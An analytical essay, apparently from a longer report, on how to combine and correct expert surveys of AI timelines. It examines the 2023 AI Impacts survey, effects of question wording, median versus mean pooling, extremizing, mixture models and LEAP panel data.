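Forecasters underestimated AI progress on eight questions: the tournament's four AI questions, LEAP's questions on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons, and the 2024 survey's mathematics question. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all eight would point the same way only once in 128 times, so this result would be good evidence for a shift.

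The eight forecast errors are far from independent, however. The same improvements in AI reasoning probably raised the scores on mathematics, programming and software tasks together. If the errors on any two questions had a correlation of 0.7, all eight would provide only as much information as 1.4 independent ones. An analyst who fits a shift to them is mostly measuring one surprise, the faster progress since 2024. A miss rate has the same problem, since eight errors with a common cause may amount to a single miss.

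Forecasts from other periods and about other technologies would help much more than additional benchmarks from the same years. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. Applying the shift from the Olympiad question raises these to 3% and 24%, and the mixture raises them to 6% and 13%. The climate questions due in the same year may be more informative, because by then it should be clearer whether carbon capture was a few years late or the forecasts for it had been worthless.

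## What the evidence implies for combining AI expert surveys

Most AI forecasts that have come due concern benchmark scores or company results. Governments and companies also want to know when AI could do all human work. No survey's median date for that has arrived, so analysts have to borrow any correction from other questions. The longest-running source of such forecasts is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 results, includes the phrase "sooner than we thought" in its subtitle. The 2023 round had more respondents, 2,778, and a detailed reanalysis shows how much its results depend on the method used to combine the answers.

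### From three answers to a curve

In the 2023 round, each respondent asked about timing gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities wording). The other half gave probabilities for three set horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years wording). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) fitted a gamma distribution, a two-parameter curve for positive quantities, to each person's three points and then averaged the cumulative curves, so the result is a linear pool.

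The survey had two questions about human-level AI. In one, 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, 774 people estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The pooled curve reaches 50% in 2047 for the all-tasks question and in 2116 for the all-occupations question.

### Wording moves the date as much as a correction would

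For the all-tasks question, forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years among respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording and after 34 years among those given the fixed-years wording. The published figure of 24 years combines the two groups. AI Impacts assigned the wording at random, so the gap comes from the wording and not from who answered. If the survey had used only one wording, the headline year would have been either 2040 or 2057.

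Halving the fixed-years group's horizons gives the other group's uncorrected answer, so a shift fitted to old forecasts with one wording could be badly wrong for forecasts with the other. The fixed-years wording gave systematically later dates, both for human-level AI and across the survey's milestones, so at most one of the two groups can be calibrated. The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, and as the forecast dates for these pass, analysts can score the two groups separately. If one wording turns out much better, the best correction may simply be to give its answers more weight.

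The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even harder to explain. It was more than 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although occupations are made up of tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect AI to be better than people at everything and then sit unused for generations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that the date for occupations is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

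Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the all-tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the all-occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date for all occupations.

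No plausible shift reconciles the two answers. Halving the all-occupations horizon moves its date from 2116 to about 2070, which is still later than the uncorrected all-tasks date of 2047. Reaching 2047 takes a multiplier of 0.26, and people who quote only the all-tasks figure are in effect applying it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that reported at least one of the two dates, six gave only the all-tasks date and one gave both.

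Selection effects, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also discusses, look small compared with the factor-of-two effect of question wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers it contacted took part. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected human-level AI sooner. Correcting for their underrepresentation would raise their weight by about a fifth and move the pooled date slightly earlier. Reweighting also can't fix a limitation Grace and colleagues acknowledge, that the respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

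### Means, medians and odds

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with different choices at each step. For his preferred curve, he weighted the two human-level questions equally and took the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean.

| Question and pooling rule | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
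| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, close to the published 2116.)

The combined curve reaches 80% in 2103, before the all-tasks curve does, even though half its weight comes from the much later occupations answers. This happens because the combined curve uses the median. A few people who expect human-level AI almost immediately raise the early part of a mean curve, and a few who think it may take many centuries lower the late part. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either group is, so its curve starts lower, ends higher and concentrates the probability in fewer years. This has much the same effect as extremizing, though no one has shown that the respondents hold separate evidence. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because taking the median probability for each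 year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability.

The choice matters most for full automation of occupations, where one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another gave probabilities near one. If 55% of a panel says 2% and the other 45% says 98%, the mean is 45% and the median is 2%. If 10% of the panel then switches from 2% to 98%, the mean rises to 55%, but the median jumps to 98%.

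The median is good at removing scattered individual errors. Here, though, the two camps probably hold different views of how AI progress works, and the larger camp's size is a poor reason to discard the smaller camp's forecasts unless the larger camp also has a better record. The mean is therefore the safer choice for this question. The case for the median is better for the all-tasks question, where Adamczewski did not find such a strong split.

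A third method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds. This method did well in the geopolitical tournament. It is sensitive to extreme forecasts. If two experts say 1% and 10%, the result is 3.2%, but if the first expert lowers her forecast to 0.1%, the result falls to 1.0%. The same change lowers the plain average only from 5.5% to 5.05%.

In the AI survey, this sensitivity makes the method unusable. A single answer of exactly 0% or 100% pulls the whole pool to that value, and if both are present the result is undefined. These answers are common. The median respondent put the chance of full automation of occupations within ten years at 0%.

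Analysts can cap the answers before taking their geometric mean, but the cap then largely determines the result. Adamczewski found that for both human-level questions, the plain average roughly matches the geometric mean of answers capped at 10% and 90%. A mixture model with a 20% miss rate and a 50% base rate has the same floor and ceiling. By using the plain average, Grace and colleagues therefore already discounted individual certainty about as much as someone who thought one respondent in five had missed completely. An analyst who corrects each answer for misses and then takes a plain average may be making much the same correction twice.

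The choice of fitted distribution matters much less. A gamma curve can pass through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three, and the original fitting method sometimes ignored the third. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that pass through every point, and the pooled curve barely changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and a plain average changes little whether one person's curve gives 90% or 99.98%. An analyst who adjusts each person's log odds before pooling should still use the curves that pass through every point, because the difference is large on that scale.

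### A mixture of opinions

The survey's linear pool is already a mixture over opinions, and those opinions vary widely. The middle 70% of respondents gave horizons of 7 to 50 years for a 50% chance of reaching the all-tasks milestone. If some respondents have missed completely and others haven't, the pool gives weight to both.

Pooling the forecasts gives no extra weight to the possibility that all of them are wrong together. Respondents to the all-tasks question all had to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. If a war or an economic collapse stops AI research, every curve in the pool is wrong for the same reason. If there is a 10% chance of a disruption that prevents the milestone by 2047, the pooled 50% for that year should be 45%, however many respondents there are.

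Other shared assumptions are unstated and harder to find. Respondents may all assume that people will keep doing most AI research, or that regulators will let the work go on. A larger sample doesn't expose this kind of error. The confidence band around the 2023 curve is narrower than the one for 2022, but Grace and colleagues explain that this reflects the larger sample, not convergence of opinion.

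### Three corrections to the all-tasks curve

The published all-tasks curve gives 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. A shift that halves every horizon, counting from 2023, moves these dates to 2027, 2035 and about 2067. Extremizing and the mixture keep the dates and change the probabilities. The table uses an extremizing exponent of 1.5 and a mixture with a 20% miss rate and a 50% chance at each date after a miss. The shift's figures are interpolated from the published curve, except the one for 2110, which is extrapolated.

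| Correction | By 2031 | By 2047 | By 2110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Horizons halved | 37% | 68% | 89% |
| Extremized | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| Mixture | 26% | 50% | 74% |

The shift and extremizing give the same answer by 2110, but for 2031 one answer is more than three times the other. For planning over the next few years, the choice of correction matters far more than the choice between exponents such as 1.3 and 1.5. Someone who had already decided what the answer should be could also defend any of the three corrections.

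The first of these dates is 2031. Halving the horizons improves the expected log score for that date if the true chance of arrival by then is above about 28%. The mixture improves it if the chance is above 23%, and extremizing improves it only if the chance is below 15%. One milestone will provide little evidence, but the thresholds show how likely someone must think arrival by 2031 is to expect each correction to help.

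The mixture row depends heavily on the probabilities assumed in a miss. A 50% chance at each date is a reasonable way to express ignorance about a single yes/no question, but it makes no sense as a distribution over dates because it gives the same 50% to 2023, before the respondents had finished answering. The next table keeps the miss rate at 20% and varies the probabilities assumed in a miss.

| In the event of a miss | By 2031 | By 2047 | By 2110 |
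|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at each date | 26% | 50% | 74% |
| 2% chance of arrival each year | 19% | 48% | 81% |
| 90% by 2031, certain by 2047 | 34% | 60% | 84% |
| Never arrives | 16% | 40% | 64% |

The second row is almost identical to the uncorrected curve because the miss distribution and the pool are both broad, and mixing two broad distributions changes little. The same correction would change a single confident expert's forecast much more. A mixture is useful for this survey only if the analyst can name a specific mistake the experts share and say whether correcting it would move the forecast earlier or later.

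### What would justify each one

To justify halving the time experts forecast, an analyst needs past forecasts by similar people, on similar questions, that came true in about half the forecast time. The analyst also has to count the milestones that haven't been reached yet. The recent expert forecasts that Todd scored mostly suggest shortening the forecast time, though the 2016 survey's forecasts for games and robotics do not.

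The 2023 survey allows a more direct test. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, respondents thought AI was 22 years from proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years from solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years after the survey. Halving the horizons would have given about 2034 and 2037, which is much closer but still at least eight years too late. This supports shifting forecasts for mathematics earlier, but it is little evidence of how large the shift should be for surgery or house wiring, which the same survey covered.

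Researchers also correct their own forecasts from one survey to the next. The all-tasks horizon fell by about a third within 15 months, from 37 years in the 2022 survey to 24 in the 2023 survey, which used a new sample of researchers. In the previous six years, the forecast date had moved by only one year. A multiplier that suited the 2022 answers would therefore overcorrect the 2023 ones.

Extremizing is justified only with evidence that the respondents are calibrated and know different things. Disagreement among them isn't enough, because much of it comes from wording. If one group says 17 years and another says 34 because they saw different versions of the question, the gap doesn't show that they know different things. An exponent fitted to that disagreement would make the combined forecast more confident because of a flaw in the questionnaire. The respondents also publish at the same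 six venues and presumably read many of the same papers. Nothing in the survey supports an exponent above 1 for the all-tasks curve.

The best evidence for a mixture would be a record of how often whole fields have been wrong about what would happen, rather than when. The Japanese surveys and the 1964 panel provide something like that, but their failure rates mix shared misses with individual ones, and neither included a forecast comparable to full automation. They make a miss rate of 20% believable but don't determine it. Their misses also mostly concern technologies that failed to arrive, whereas the recent mathematical miss was in the other direction. An analyst who takes the miss rate from history still has to decide how to divide it between "much sooner" and "never".

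### Disagreement between experts and doubt within them

A pooled forecast can be uncertain because the experts disagree or because each of them is unsure. For a yes/no question, the split is exact. If expert i gives the probability pᵢ and the average is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first term on the right is the experts' own uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between them. If everyone on a panel says 50%, all the uncertainty is the experts' own. If half say 0% and half say 100%, the pooled forecast is still 50%, but all the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

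Adamczewski's tables of raw answers allow a rough estimate of how much of the total variance in the 2023 survey comes from disagreement between respondents. On the all-tasks question, respondents given the fixed-years wording put the average probability of arrival within 20 years at 34.7%, so the total variance is 0.347 × 0.653, or 0.227. The middle 70% of their answers ran from 4% to 75%, which suggests a variance between respondents of about 0.08, or roughly a third of the total. For all occupations within 50 years, the average was 25% and the middle 70% of answers ran from 0% to 60%, so disagreement makes up about two-fifths of the total.

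These shares matter because the corrections treat disagreement differently, and the right treatment depends on why experts disagree. The formula gives only the amount of disagreement. If experts answered carelessly, the analyst should remove the resulting variation, which a median does well. If each has seen different evidence, the pooled forecast should move further from the base rate. If they hold rival theories and nobody can tell which is right, the disagreement should stay in the forecast.

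Repeated surveys of the same people help to identify careless variation. Panelists in LEAP, a monthly panel on AI, forecast AI's impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, using a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, of those who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some of this movement must reflect real changes of mind after nine eventful months, but news that pushed everyone the same way would not have produced nearly as many large falls as large rises. Pooling cancels much of this movement, and the experts' average rose by only 0.20. LEAP's panelists are not especially hasty. Murphy and colleagues report that they took a median of 44 minutes per survey in the first three rounds, while AI Impacts says its own survey takes about 15 minutes.

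LEAP's figures for artificial general intelligence need a different adjustment. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, she gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These probabilities are conditional on arrival this century, so each has to be multiplied by 0.8. That leaves about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the 50% date from 2050 to the late 2050s. A mixture model with a 20% chance of "never" uses the same arithmetic, but here the experts supplied the 20%. An analyst who then subtracts another 20% for non-arrival needs a reason to think the experts' figure is too low. The dates also seem to describe the typical expert's own uncertainty, so they leave out much of the disagreement among experts that a linear pool would keep.

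Some survey answers aren't probabilities. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that LEAP's average expert sees a 23% chance that the world will closely match a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030. But LEAP asked experts what share of panelists would choose that scenario as the closest match, and the Forecasting Research Institute later reworded its report to reflect this. Applying an exponent or a miss rate to that 23% would be meaningless, because an expert could be sure that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of her colleagues to say that it has.

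### From benchmarks to full automation

Nearly all the evidence for shifting AI dates earlier comes from benchmarks and similar tests. Applying it to the all-tasks curve requires a link between test scores and the automation of work, and that link is weak even for programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used METR's time horizons to forecast automated coding, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) now lists as a huge weakness of this method that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. So even if experts underestimated how fast time horizons would grow, it doesn't follow that they were equally wrong about when coding will be automated.

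They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and extrapolate from that. Forecasts of this speed-up would be better data for estimating a correction because they concern work inside a company, but few such forecasts have reached their target dates.

Forecasters don't all err in the same direction on benchmarks, either. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews how its staff did in the survey of forecasts for 2025. Jonas Vollmer placed 10th of 413 forecasters, but his worst result relative to other forecasters was on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, where he expected too much progress. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen had their worst results on RE-Bench, where they also expected too much progress.

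Full automation also depends on the slowest task. Suppose it requires ten abilities, and experts expect the last of them in 24 years. If nine arrive in half the expected time but the last, perhaps delicate manual work, arrives on schedule, the date of full automation doesn't change. Benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to score on a computer, and AI has improved fastest at many of these. A shift fitted to benchmarks could be right for most human tasks but wrong for the date when AI can do every task. The shift should work better for LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence, which excludes physical work and requires AI to do 90% of the remaining tasks in each occupation.

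The strongest argument on the other side is that if AI can take over AI research, it may speed up progress on the slow tasks as well. The 2023 respondents took this possibility seriously, but the survey asked about it as something that would follow human-level AI. The median respondent gave even odds that the general argument was broadly correct, and a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of the all-tasks milestone. If AI starts to speed up AI research well before that milestone, many of the respondents' dates may be too late.

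There is some evidence that AI has started to speed up AI progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecasts sharply earlier. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, all of them thought it likely to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work down.

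A mixture model needs a specific shared mistake like this one. If an analyst gives a 20% chance that AI-driven research makes the 2023 dates far too late, and a 90% chance of the all-tasks milestone by 2031 in that case, the pooled 20% for 2031 becomes 34%. That is close to the 37% from halving every horizon, but a multiplier fitted to old benchmark forecasts would not change with new evidence about AI-driven research, while the mixture would. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If later measurements settle near 1.3, the analyst should lower the chance that the dates are far too late, which moves the 2031 forecast back towards the survey's figure.
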